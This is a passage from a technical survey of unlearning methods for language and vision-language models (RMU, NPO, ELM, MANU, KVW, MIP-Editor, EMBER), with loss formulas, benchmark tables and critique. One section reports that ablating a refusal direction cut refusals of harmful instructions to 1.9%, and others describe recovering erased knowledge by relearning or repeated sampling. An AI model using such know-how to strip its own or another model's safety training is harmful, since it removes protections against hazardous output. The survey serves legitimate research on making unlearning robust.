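unless $1 + \lambda\,u \cdot d$ happens to be zero. A probe trained on the edited states would thus be able to recover whatever a probe could read from the original ones. Projection at $\alpha = 1$ does destroy the positive component along its direction, but only in the tokens it edits and only from that layer on.

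## Retraining the model so that its hidden states move

Training can change the model's weights, so nobody can simply switch the edit off. In most training-based unlearning, the developer writes a loss that falls as the model forgets, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower it. Some of these losses depend only on the model's answers, while others also include a target for its hidden states.

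### Losses on the answer alone

Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer $y$ after a question $x$, which may include an image. Let $\pi_0$ be the same probability in the original model. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the forget-set answers directly. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, write its loss, up to a constant factor, as

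$$L_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Ordinary training would maximise this quantity. The logarithm has no lower limit, so the loss can always fall further, and the updates can ruin the model. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set as a counterweight:

$$L_{\mathrm{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

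Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as the answer becomes less likely. With $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)$, its loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \sigma\big(-\beta \log \rho(y)\big)\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\big(1 + \rho(y)^{\beta}\big)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ a positive setting. Compared with gradient ascent, each example's update has a weight of $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$. This weight is 1 at the start, when $\rho = 1$, and falls towards zero. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Dang and colleagues used, it falls slowly. An answer that has become ten billion times less likely still has a weight of 0.18.

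None of these losses says what the model should answer instead. A developer can supply a replacement by training on a refusal such as "I don't know", written $y_{\mathrm{idk}}$ here:

$$L_{\mathrm{IDK}} = -\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{idk}} \mid x)\right].$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the refusal and lowers the original answer together:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_{\mathrm{idk}}) - \beta \log \rho(y)\big)\right].$$

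Without the refusal term, this is NPO.

All five losses depend only on the probabilities of answers. The model computes these from the last layer's hidden states, and many different hidden states in the earlier layers can lead to the same probabilities. Suppose the three image tokens of the earlier example stay at $(3, 4)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and training only changes a late attention layer so that it ignores the first dimension. The model stops giving the answer, and the loss is as low as if the tokens had lost the concept. Gradient descent updates every trainable layer, so the earlier hidden states may move too, but the loss does not determine where they go.

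### Pushing forget-set states to one point

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) includes the hidden states in the loss. It comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which also introduced WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. Let $h_\theta$ be the hidden state at a chosen layer $\ell$ of the model in training, and $h_0$ the corresponding state in the original model. The loss is

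$$L_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\lVert h_\theta - c\,u\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\lVert h_\theta - h_0\rVert_2^2,$$

where $u$ is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training, $c$ is a positive scale and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain term. The first term pulls all forget-set states towards the same point, $cu$. The second keeps retain-set states near their old values.

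RMU usually trains only layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it, according to *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025). Earlier layers therefore produce the same states as before. Later layers also keep their weights and any facts stored in them, but they no longer receive the input that would retrieve those facts.

Since $u$ has length 1, a state that reaches the target has length $c$, whatever its original length. If RMU's loss reached zero with $c = 10$ and $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, all three tokens in the example would move to $(6, 8)$. Their activation mass would rise from 7 to 30 and their summed concept component from 4 to 18, but a probe at that layer could recover nothing about the original tokens because their states would be identical. Adding a constant vector at run time would preserve the differences between tokens. In practice, RMU training only approaches the target.

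Developers normally choose a $c$ that lengthens the states, though a small $c$ would shorten them. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes Adaptive RMU, which adjusts $c$ to the length of the forget-set states in the original model. Length matters because a block's output turns a long state less than a short one. A perpendicular output of length 5 turns a state of length 5 by 45 degrees, but a state of length 100 by less than 3 degrees. A long misdirected state therefore keeps pointing roughly the same way through many layers. This fits the view, which Dang and colleagues attribute to Li, Pan and colleagues, that forgetting may come from the increased length and not from any specific direction.

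The direction has to stay the same during training. Dang and colleagues tested this on the text-only model Zephyr-7B, using a variant that adds $cu$ to the original state. With a fixed $u$, accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When they drew a new $u$ at every step, accuracy fell only to 53.1%, because successive updates pulled in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out.

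RMU's direction is also only partly random. The method draws each entry of $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then scales the vector to length 1, so every entry is positive. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two vectors drawn this way have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 (the average product of two independent entries, 1/4, divided by the average square of one, 1/3). Separate RMU runs therefore send hidden states to roughly the same region.

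*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) argues that this collapse is more drastic than forgetting requires. Its method, PINT, is meant to make forget-set states independent of the next token. If the model should forget that someone's father was a florist, the states before the word "florist" can still differ from one another, as long as they carry no information about which word follows. RMU's loss is an upper bound on PINT's, so a model that fully satisfies RMU also satisfies PINT, but the reverse doesn't hold.

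### ELM and the length of hidden states

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) is a useful method to compare with Spatial Credit Redistribution because Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, measured ELM's effect on the length of hidden states.

ELM builds its training target from the original model's own predictions. The researchers place one of two short prefixes before a text about the unwanted subject. The prefix $c_-$ presents the text as the work of an expert in, say, bioweapons, and $c_+$ presents it as the work of a novice. The model should then give the next token $x_t$ the probability

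$$P_{\mathrm{erased}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{P(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta},$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\eta$ sets the strength. For example, suppose that only two continuations are possible, a technical term and a vague phrase, each with a probability of 0.5. The expert prefix gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and the novice prefix 0.1 and 0.9. With $\eta = 1$, the new probabilities are proportional to $0.5 \times 0.1/0.6$ and $0.5 \times 0.9/0.4$, or about 7% and 93% after rescaling.

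The loss compares the model's predictions with this target on the forget set and with the original model's predictions on the retain set. For smaller models, a third term trains the model on fluent text sampled from the modified distribution. Like NPO's loss, ELM's depends only on the model's outputs. The hidden states change early in the network because Gandikota and colleagues train only low-rank adapters (small added matrices) in the early layers.

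ELM was compared with RMU on several models. Perplexity here measures how unlikely the edited model's text about the erased subject is according to another language model, so a lower value suggests more fluent text. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
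| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% | 10.9 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, original | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% | 3.6 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% | 3.0 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% | 7.4 |

On Zephyr, the two methods forget equally well, and ELM writes more fluently. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, ELM forgets far more, but its text has higher perplexity. Gandikota and colleagues present better fluency as a general advantage of ELM, which the Llama figures don't support.

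The researchers also trained linear probes to read the right answers to WMDP questions from Zephyr's hidden states. After either method, the probes did little better than chance at every layer. By that test, both methods removed the knowledge, although the low scores in the earliest layers are weak evidence. RMU normally leaves the layers before the ones it trains unchanged, so it can't have caused the low scores there. The original model's hidden states probably don't contain the answer in readable form that early.

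The two methods differ more clearly in the lengths of their hidden states. On forget-set text, both produced abnormal lengths in the early layers. The lengths stayed abnormal through all the remaining layers with RMU, but returned to normal in the middle layers with ELM. RMU's loss requires an unusual state at layer $\ell$ and doesn't constrain the later layers. ELM's loss rewards plausible text, which the later layers can presumably produce only from states like those they normally receive.

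Gandikota and colleagues suspect that the lasting disturbance makes RMU's text less fluent, but their own experiments allow another explanation. Without its fluency term, ELM's perplexity on Zephyr was 29.8, worse than RMU's 24.8, so ELM's advantage there depends on the extra training on fluent text. Normal length also doesn't show that a state has lost the concept, which is what the probes test.

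Every model in these experiments was text-only, so it is not yet known whether ELM would have the same effect on the hidden states of image tokens.

### Sending states towards a chosen concept

RMU's target has no intended meaning, but a developer could choose one that does. Dang and colleagues tried this on text-only models. They trained a probe to separate two kinds of prompts, such as harmful and harmless instructions, and used the probe's weights, scaled to length 1, as a concept direction $w$. They then replaced RMU's target $cu$ with one of two others:

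$$h_0 + c\,w \quad \text{(representational addition)}, \qquad h_0 - c\,(h_0 \cdot w)\,w \quad \text{(representational ablation)}.$$

At $c = 1$, the ablation target is an ordinary projection, but the researchers set $c$ to 50 or 60 for the truthfulness experiments. With $c = 50$, a component of 3 has a target of $3 - 150 = -147$. This "ablation" reverses and enlarges the component instead of removing it, as the best settings of ProjectAway also do.

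The choice of direction had little effect on forgetting but a large effect on the model's other behaviour. In Llama-3-8B, adding a refusal direction lowered WMDP accuracy from 58.7% to 31.8%, and adding a random one lowered it to 34.0%. But the refusal direction also raised refusals of harmless instructions from 3.8% to 100%, while the random direction raised them only to 4.8%. Ablating the refusal direction cut refusals of harmful instructions from 98.1% to 1.9%, so removing hazardous knowledge this way would also disable much of the model's safety training.

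Other directions had similarly specific effects. A truthfulness direction raised Zephyr's score on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions from 39.0% to 44.9%, and ablating it lowered the score to 26.1%. A direction for naming capitals raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on that task from 11.9% to 70.4% when the prompt contained only the country's name and the word "Label". Some unrelated tasks were also affected, although Dang and colleagues say they were not. In Zephyr, a direction for past tenses lowered accuracy on capitals from 24.6% to 2.1%, and even a random direction lowered it to 11.2%.

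These side effects appeared on inputs outside both training sets. The retain set was Wikipedia text, which looks little like an instruction or a quiz question, so the retain term probably did little to protect the model's behaviour on such prompts. A random target can also cause side effects. In one run, Mistral gave an invalid answer to 93.2% of positive film reviews when asked to classify them as positive or negative.

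Adding the same concept directions while the model ran, without any training, produced the side behaviours but not selective forgetting. Accuracy on WMDP and MMLU either stayed the same or fell together. The selectivity thus comes from training on separate forget and retain sets, and the side behaviours come from the direction. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may only mask the knowledge in the weights, and expect that attacks could recover it.

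### Applying these losses to images and text

In a vision-language model, the developer also has to decide how to present the forget examples. In *Words Before Pixels*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three formats with an NPO-style loss on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using forget examples from VLGuard, a collection of unsafe requests about images. They presented each example as the original image and question, as a written description with the question, or as an image alone.

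Replacing some of the original training pairs with text was an effective way to teach the model to stop complying. On a combined score for forgetting and preserved ability, training on the original pairs reached 0.524 and training on text alone reached 0.575. Replacing randomly chosen pairs with text reached 0.826, and using gradients to choose which pairs to replace reached 0.847. Almost all of the improvement therefore comes from mixing the two formats, and the choice of examples adds little. But the forgetting measure counts an irrelevant reply as a success, so it doesn't show whether the model is declining requests or failing to understand them.

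Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multi-Modal LLM Unlearning*, studied the supervision target, which is the output the model should learn to give instead of the forgotten answer. To estimate how much private information the targets contain, they trained a model that had never seen the private facts on the targets alone and tested how many facts it learned. They measured distribution shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{tar}} \,\Vert\, p_{\mathrm{original}})$, which grows as the target moves away from the original model's predictions.

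Refusals contain little private information but are far from the original predictions. Two other methods, UNDIAL and ASU, stay closer by training the model on altered outputs of a frozen copy of itself, the teacher. UNDIAL lowers the teacher's scores for private words. To make the model forget, ASU spreads the teacher's attention more evenly across tokens by dividing the attention scores by a temperature $T$ above 1 before the softmax. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12 at $T = 1$, but 0.58 and 0.42 at $T = 6$. Too much flattening also damages the model's use of images. In Gemma4-E4B, raising the image temperature from 1.75 to 2 and the text temperature from 2.75 to 3 lowered the score for describing retain-set images from 0.63 to 0.40.

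Gu and colleagues' own method, FPD, sets the largest feed-forward activations in the teacher to zero. It does this at the image tokens for questions with an image, and at names and other key words in the question and answer for text questions. The student, the model being trained, then learns to match the teacher's altered output probabilities. Gu and colleagues describe the selected activations as the ones most strongly associated with private information, but FPD selects them only by size. For Qwen3.5-9B, it zeroes half of all activations at image tokens. Zeroing the same number at random left more private information in the target probabilities, so size is a useful but crude guide. FPD directly changes hidden activations only in the teacher, and the student's loss constrains its outputs but not its hidden states.

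In the main experiments, the researchers first taught the models about 1,000 invented people, each with a face and private details. The table shows results for Gemma4-E4B after attempts to make it forget 5% of these people. The first four columns give the share of answers that contained the correct private detail. "Attacks" is the average success rate of attempts to recover forgotten details, and "general" is the average score on two broad image-and-text benchmarks. SMFA trains on refusals but filters the updates to protect abilities the model should keep.

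| Method | Forget, with image | Forget, text only | Retain, with image | Retain, text only | Attacks | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.3% | 79.0% | 83.1% | 80.8% | 68.9% | 46.5% |
| Gradient difference | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% | – | – |
| "I don't know" | 4.0% | 1.3% | 43.9% | 51.2% | 8.8% | 35.1% |
| SMFA | 55.1% | 50.3% | 74.1% | 72.9% | 47.2% | 38.8% |
| ASU | 26.3% | 30.3% | 57.6% | 63.4% | 25.9% | 38.3% |
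| UNDIAL | 34.0% | 40.0% | 76.5% | 74.4% | 36.5% | 42.3% |
| FPD | 6.3% | 7.3% | 57.8% | 63.3% | 10.1% | 39.8% |

After gradient difference, the model produced mostly meaningless text. FPD forgot nearly as much as refusal training and preserved more, which supports the claim that it better balances forgetting and preserving. It still damaged retained knowledge substantially. With an image, the share of correct answers about people the model should remember fell from 83.1% to 57.8%. UNDIAL kept that share at 76.5% but left in place about a third of the details it was meant to remove.

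Gu and colleagues conclude that private information in the target hinders forgetting and that distribution shift harms the model's other abilities. Strengthening UNDIAL or ASU changed both properties together, so those experiments can't separate their effects. A test of FPD's text targets separates them better. FPD normally restores the teacher's original scores at the positions of private answer words. Without this step, the distribution shift in Gemma rose from 4.0 to 11.5, while the private information in the target stayed low (6.7% with the step and 4.3% without it). Accuracy on retained text questions fell from 63.3% to 58.4%. Distribution shift therefore seems to cause some harm, though the drop in accuracy was small given that the shift nearly tripled.

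In one example, the targets led to different kinds of forgetting. For a person whose invented profession was quantum research analyst, the refusal-trained model declined to name the profession or say what the person was wearing. FPD correctly described the black leather jacket and gave the profession as "Wildlife Conservationist". That answer hides the private fact, but for a real person it would replace the fact with a false one.

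The average attack score makes recovery look harder than it is. It includes a test in which the model must read the question from an image, and even the original model revealed the detail in only 29.4% of those attempts. Repeating a question was more effective. FPD gave the private detail in about 7% of ordinary answers, but for 16% of questions, at least one of five random samples revealed it. With refusal training, the rate rose from about 3% to 11%. All the attacks use prompts and sampled answers, and none reads hidden states or retrains the model. A student that still encoded the profession internally but almost never gave it as an answer could therefore do well against all of them.

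## Weakening the neurons that carry the knowledge

RMU leaves most stored facts in the weights and changes the hidden states that would retrieve them. Other methods edit the individual feed-forward neurons that researchers think store the facts. They look for neurons that matter for questions about the forget set, then shrink, delete or retrain them. MANU and Knowledge Vector Weakening use no gradient training, while MIP-Editor combines this approach with a loss like RMU's.

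### Evidence that feed-forward layers store facts

A neuron here is one unit $i$ of the feed-forward sum $\sum_i m_i v_i$. On the storage view, its value vector $v_i$ holds a piece of knowledge. Newer models such as Llama use a more complex feed-forward layer, but *KUDA* (2026), a paper on text-only models, treats its storage mechanism as functionally equivalent.

Most of the evidence for this view comes from language models. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, extend the view by analogy to vision encoders, whose architecture is similar. They also compared activations in the language model's layers after earlier methods had used questions with images to unlearn invented people. Clear traces of the knowledge remained when the same questions were asked as text alone. They infer that image and text inputs activate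 different neurons for the same person.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test on Qwen2.5-VL in *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They kept only the highest-scoring neurons in each layer and set the rest to zero. The model's answers began to recover once they kept more than 32 neurons per layer, and were best at about 512. A limited set of neurons can therefore support the answers. But this doesn't show that those neurons store the facts, because a neuron that only passes a person's identity to a later layer would look just as important.

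### MANU: pruning by modality

Modality-Aware Neuron Unlearning (MANU), the method of Liu and colleagues, scores neurons in the feed-forward layers of both the vision encoder and the language model. It runs the forget set and the retain set through the model, each once with images and once as text alone. For each neuron, let $p$ be the average absolute activation with images and $q$ the average without them. The first score is

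$$I_{\mathrm{abs}} = \frac{|p - q|}{p + q + \epsilon}.$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ only keeps the denominator above zero. A second score, $I_{\mathrm{freq}}$, has the same form but counts how often the activation exceeds a threshold. A third, $I_{\mathrm{rms}}$, uses summed squares and takes the square root of the ratio. The fourth, $I_{\mathrm{var}}$, measures how much the activation varies within each modality. MANU adds the four scores to get an importance $I$ for each data set, and then ranks the neurons by

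$$S_n = \frac{I(D_f, n)}{I(D_r, n) + \epsilon}.$$

The method prunes the neurons with the highest $S_n$ by setting their weights to zero. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) describes these weights as the outgoing weights, which correspond to the value vector.

Three of the four scores measure a preference for one modality, not a connection to the forgotten person. Suppose one neuron has an average activation of 4 for both a person's photograph and their name, while another has 0.2 for the photograph and 0 for the name. The first neuron's $I_{\mathrm{abs}}$ is 0 and the second's is almost 1, although the first seems more likely to link the face and the name to the same facts. Only $I_{\mathrm{var}}$ can give the first neuron a high score. $I_{\mathrm{var}}$ also has no upper limit, while the other three scores can't exceed 1, so it may make up most of the sum for strongly active neurons.

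Liu and colleagues tested MANU on MLLMU-Bench. The table shows classification accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged over questions with and without images, when the forget set contains 10% of the invented profiles.

| | Forget | Test | Retain | Celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.2% | 47.4% | 46.7% | 51.8% |
| Gradient difference | 41.6% | 39.1% | 43.7% | 40.9% |
| NPO | 47.4% | 46.4% | 44.8% | 47.9% |
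| MANU, 2% of neurons pruned | 38.4% | 37.2% | 44.9% | 48.0% |
| MANU, 5% pruned | 37.8% | 35.5% | 41.6% | 45.0% |
| MANU, 10% pruned | 34.8% | 32.9% | 34.2% | 43.1% |

Pruning 2% of the neurons with MANU made the model forget more than gradient difference or NPO did, and preserved at least as much of its other knowledge. Raising the share from 2% to 10% lowered accuracy by another 3.6 percentage points on the forget set but by another 10.7 points on the retain set, so the additional neurons were mostly ones the model used for other people.

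MANU needs little compute because it uses only forward passes and no gradient updates. Liu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and say its robustness to attacks still needs testing. They fine-tuned the model on the invented profiles shortly before erasing them, so the results may not carry over to facts learned in pretraining.

### Knowledge Vector Weakening: shrinking what the forget set uses

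Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Vector Weakening*, score neurons by how strongly the model uses them when it answers. Their method, KVW, averages each neuron's coefficient over the answer tokens, which gives $C_f$ for the forget set and $C_r$ for the retain set. It then computes

$$A_i = \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{C_{f,i}}{C_{r,i}}\right), \qquad v_i \leftarrow e^{-\gamma A_i}\,v_i,$$

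where $\gamma$ sets the strength. A neuron that is no more active on the forget set than on the retain set keeps its value vector. For all others, the scaling factor simplifies to $(C_{r,i}/C_{f,i})^{\gamma}$. (The logarithm requires positive averages, but coefficients in gated feed-forward layers like LLaVA's can be negative, and the published formulas don't cover that case.)

KVW repeats this step for each batch of the forget set, so the factors multiply. If a neuron is twice as active on the forget set and $\gamma = 0.02$, one batch shrinks its value vector by 1.4%. After about 116 batches, a fifth of its length remains. A larger forget set therefore produces a stronger edit at the same $\gamma$.

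The third token from the earlier example, $(0, 1)$, can illustrate the effect of a factor of 0.2. It has no component along the concept direction $t = (1, 0)$. Suppose two neurons in the next feed-forward layer respond to it, the first with $m_1 = 2$ and $v_1 = (3, 1)$, and the second with $m_2 = 1$ and $v_2 = (0, 2)$.

| | Original | $v_1$ scaled by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron's contribution | (6, 2) | (1.2, 0.4) |
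| Second neuron's contribution | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Output of the layer | (6, 4) | (1.2, 2.4) |
| Token after adding the output | (6, 5) | (1.2, 3.4) |
| Concept component ÷ length | 0.77 | 0.33 |

The layer now adds a fifth as much of the concept, but after the next block normalises the token, the concept component is still more than two fifths of what it was before the edit. The edit also cut the first neuron's contribution to the second dimension, which stands for everything else in the image, from 2 to 0.4. Scaling shrinks a neuron's whole value vector, so it can't weaken the concept component alone.

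The direction of $v_1$ stays the same at any factor above zero. Suppose one person activates this neuron with a coefficient of 2 and another with 4. Their contributions are now $0.4v_1$ and $0.8v_1$, so the second is still twice as large. Multiplying the value vector by five would restore the original neuron exactly. KVW doesn't change the keys, so the coefficients in the first layer it edits also stay the same for any given input, and a probe that reads them would work as well as before. MANU goes further by setting the vector to zero, which leaves no direction to restore.

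### How well KVW forgets

Kim and colleagues ran their clearest test on CLEAR, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with portraits and questions about them. The model was Qwen2-VL-2B and the forget set was 5% of the authors. For each method, the researchers chose the settings that forgot most while keeping at least 95% of the original performance on retained knowledge. These are the results on one half of the test questions, with two variants of KVW in the last rows:

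| | Forget | Retain | Real faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41% | 43% | 93% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0% | 54% | 95% |
| Gradient difference | 14% | 45% | 95% |
| NPO | 21% | 43% | 95% |
| KVW | 0% | 48% | 93% |
| KVW, coefficients averaged over all tokens | 15% | 27% | 94% |
| KVW without the retain-set comparison | 0% | 0% | 96% |

KVW matched the retrained model on the forget set and came closer to it on the retain set than the other methods shown. With 10% of the authors in the forget set, its advantage over gradient difference disappeared because both methods reduced forget-set accuracy to 1% or less.

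The last row is evidence that the model uses the same neurons for several people. When KVW shrank every neuron that was active on the forget set, the model failed on all the invented authors but still recognised real faces. The neurons may hold facts about many of these authors, or they may support the kind of answer that the model learned for this benchmark. In either case, erasing one author without the others depends on small differences in neuron activity.

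Results on MLLMU-Bench were more mixed. ROUGE, the measure used, counts the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. With 5% of the profiles in the forget set, KVW lowered LLaVA's score from 0.650 to 0.561 on one half of the questions and from 0.611 to 0.567 on the other. The retrained model scored 0.556 and 0.567. With larger forget sets, KVW closed between 32% and 76% of the gap between LLaVA's original score and the retrained model's. The retrained model never saw these profiles but still scores above 0.5 because ROUGE also gives credit for ordinary phrases.

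KVW's main advantage is its efficiency. On CLEAR, it needed less computation, time and memory than retraining or any of five training-based methods, and it used about as much memory as ordinary inference. It still has to process the whole retain set once, and developers have to search for a suitable $\gamma$ and range of layers.

The edited model's captions also look more like forgetting than those produced by competing methods. For a portrait of a fictional author called Nikolai Abilov, the models unlearned by training gave either his name or a made-up one. After KVW, the model instead described a man with a long white beard holding a framed award. Kim and colleagues conclude that KVW has blocked the original route to the knowledge. The caption is consistent with that, but the knowledge may still be in the model.

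### MIP-Editor: tracing paths, then misdirecting

Li and colleagues argue that scoring neurons one at a time misses how layers work together. Their method, MIP-Editor, looks for a path that runs through the feed-forward layers, and finds one path for text and another for images. Let $F$ be the probability of the right answer, and let $\tilde w_1, \dots, \tilde w_N$ be the activations of the neurons on a candidate path. MIP-Editor scales all of them from zero to their normal values in $K$ steps and adds up the gradients:

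$$\mathrm{IGI} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde w_j \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F\left(\tfrac{k}{K}\tilde w_1, \dots, \tfrac{k}{K}\tilde w_N\right)}{\partial w_l}.$$

A large score means the answer becomes more likely as the path switches on. For the image path, MIP-Editor uses the logarithm of the probability and squares each gradient. Squaring removes the sign, which shows whether a neuron makes the right answer more or less likely. The search goes through the layers in order and adds the neuron that gives the path the highest score.

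MIP-Editor then sets the activations on both paths to zero and trains only those neurons. The training loss is that of Adaptive RMU, which takes the target's length from the original hidden state:

$$\lVert h_\theta - \lambda \lVert h_0\rVert_2\,u \rVert_2^2.$$

The vector $u$ comes from a uniform distribution over all directions, so it avoids standard RMU's bias towards vectors with only positive entries. The retain term is the same as in RMU.

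The table shows accuracy on MLLMU-Bench with 5% of the profiles in the forget set, including Li and colleagues' own run of MANU.

| | Forget, with image | Retain, with image | Forget, text only | Retain, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, original | 39.2% | 37.7% | 49.6% | 47.2% |
| MANU | 36.0% | 34.5% | 30.8% | 34.7% |
| MIP-Editor | 4.8% | 58.2% | 9.6% | 36.8% |
| MIP-Editor without misdirection | 43.6% | 46.0% | 42.8% | 52.1% |
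| Misdirection of the full model | 8.0% | 14.7% | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 56.8% | 51.6% | 50.4% | 52.6% |
| MANU | 56.0% | 52.1% | 48.8% | 52.2% |
| MIP-Editor | 38.4% | 47.2% | 36.8% | 47.3% |

On Qwen, MIP-Editor removed most of the right answers in both modalities. Retain-set accuracy rose from 37.7% to 58.2%, which Li and colleagues describe as better retention of general knowledge. But a model can't retain more than it had, so the edit must have changed how it handles these questions, perhaps through the training on retain-set examples. The 4.8% accuracy is also suspiciously low. If these are the benchmark's usual multiple-choice questions, random guessing would score higher unless each question had more than 20 options. The edited model therefore either avoids the right answers or often gives no valid answer, and a model that had never seen the profiles would do neither.

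Misdirection causes most of the forgetting. Without it, accuracy on forget-set questions with images was slightly higher than in the original model, even though the edit targeted the neurons on the paths. Restricting misdirection to selected neurons mainly limits the damage to other knowledge, since misdirecting the full model lowered retain-set accuracy to 14.7%. The high-scoring neurons are useful places to intervene, but the results don't support the idea that they hold the only copy of the facts.

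MANU did much worse here than in its own paper. Averaged over the two kinds of question, it lowered LLaVA's forget-set accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, compared with 10.5 points in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which used the same benchmark, model and share of profiles. Different settings may explain the gap, but a method whose effect varies this much is hard to rely on.

An example from CLEAR shows a side effect of misdirection. The original caption described Hina Ameen in a rocky landscape, holding a book. After MIP-Editor, the model described Maria Garcia in a lush meadow, holding a map. The edit removed the name, but it also made the model misdescribe the visible setting and object. The captions in KVW's own examples don't have this problem.

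MIP-Editor also requires a lot of computation. According to the paper's analysis, the search needs a forward and a backward pass for every candidate neuron at each of the $K$ steps, and the computation grows further with the number of layers. LLaVA's language model has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, or about 352,000 candidates, so running the search on many examples would be impractical unless the code can score large groups of neurons together. The training that follows takes little computation because it updates so few weights.

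### From neurons to learned features

If one neuron serves several concepts, an edit needs a finer unit. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) explored one option. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a hidden state from a few directions in a large dictionary:

$$h = \sum_j a_j d_j + e.$$

Most of the coefficients $a_j$ are zero, and $e$ is the part the dictionary doesn't capture. Researchers hope that each direction $d_j$, called a feature, represents one recognisable concept even where single neurons don't. If so, lowering $a_j$ weakens that concept without changing the other features.

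CRISP, a method for text-only models, trains the model to suppress features that are active on the target texts but not on neutral ones. *SAUCE* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to unlearn selected concepts in vision-language models. Features can make an edit more precise, but shrinking a feature's coefficient without setting it to zero preserves the feature's direction, as in KVW. Setting the coefficient to zero still leaves the remainder $e$ unchanged, including any trace of the concept in it.

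### Copies outside the feed-forward layers

Editing every relevant neuron would still miss knowledge stored elsewhere in the model. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) looked for such knowledge in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each word or part of a word before a language model's first layer. They studied 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and the Second World War, in two text-only models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

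Their method, EMBER, breaks the embeddings down into features that small groups of tokens share. It selects the features that belong mainly to tokens from texts about the concept, and another language model checks the selection. For each affected token $t$, EMBER then subtracts those features:

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F_C} Y_{i,t}\,z_i,$$

where $F_C$ is the set of selected features, $z_i$ is a feature's direction, $Y_{i,t}$ is its strength in that token and $\delta$ sets the strength of the edit. The edit changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary.

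The researchers combined EMBER with several methods that edit feed-forward layers, including SNMF, their own method. They then trained each edited model on a few paragraphs about the erased concept and tested how much knowledge came back. The table shows Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Guessing gives 25%, and the original model scored 84.4%.

| | After erasure | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
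| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

Adding EMBER to RMU made almost no difference to accuracy after erasure but lowered accuracy after relearning by 23 percentage points. RMU's feed-forward edit had therefore left something in the embeddings that helped the model recover the concept.

Suslik and colleagues conclude that the embeddings hold part of the knowledge, although some of EMBER's effect may have another cause. Used alone, EMBER lowered Llama's accuracy to 45.8%. Replacing the same embeddings with the vocabulary's average, which removes everything specific to each token, lowered it only to 69.6%. EMBER leaves more of each embedding in place, so removing information can't fully explain its stronger effect. EMBER often works best with $\delta$ above 1, which reverses the concept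 component, as ProjectAway's best settings do. This reversal may explain part of the effect.

EMBER has not been tested on images, and its erasure would probably be incomplete for them. A photograph enters a vision-language model through the vision encoder and the projector, so the model can process a face without using the embedding of the person's name.

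## Erasing from the image side, the text side or both

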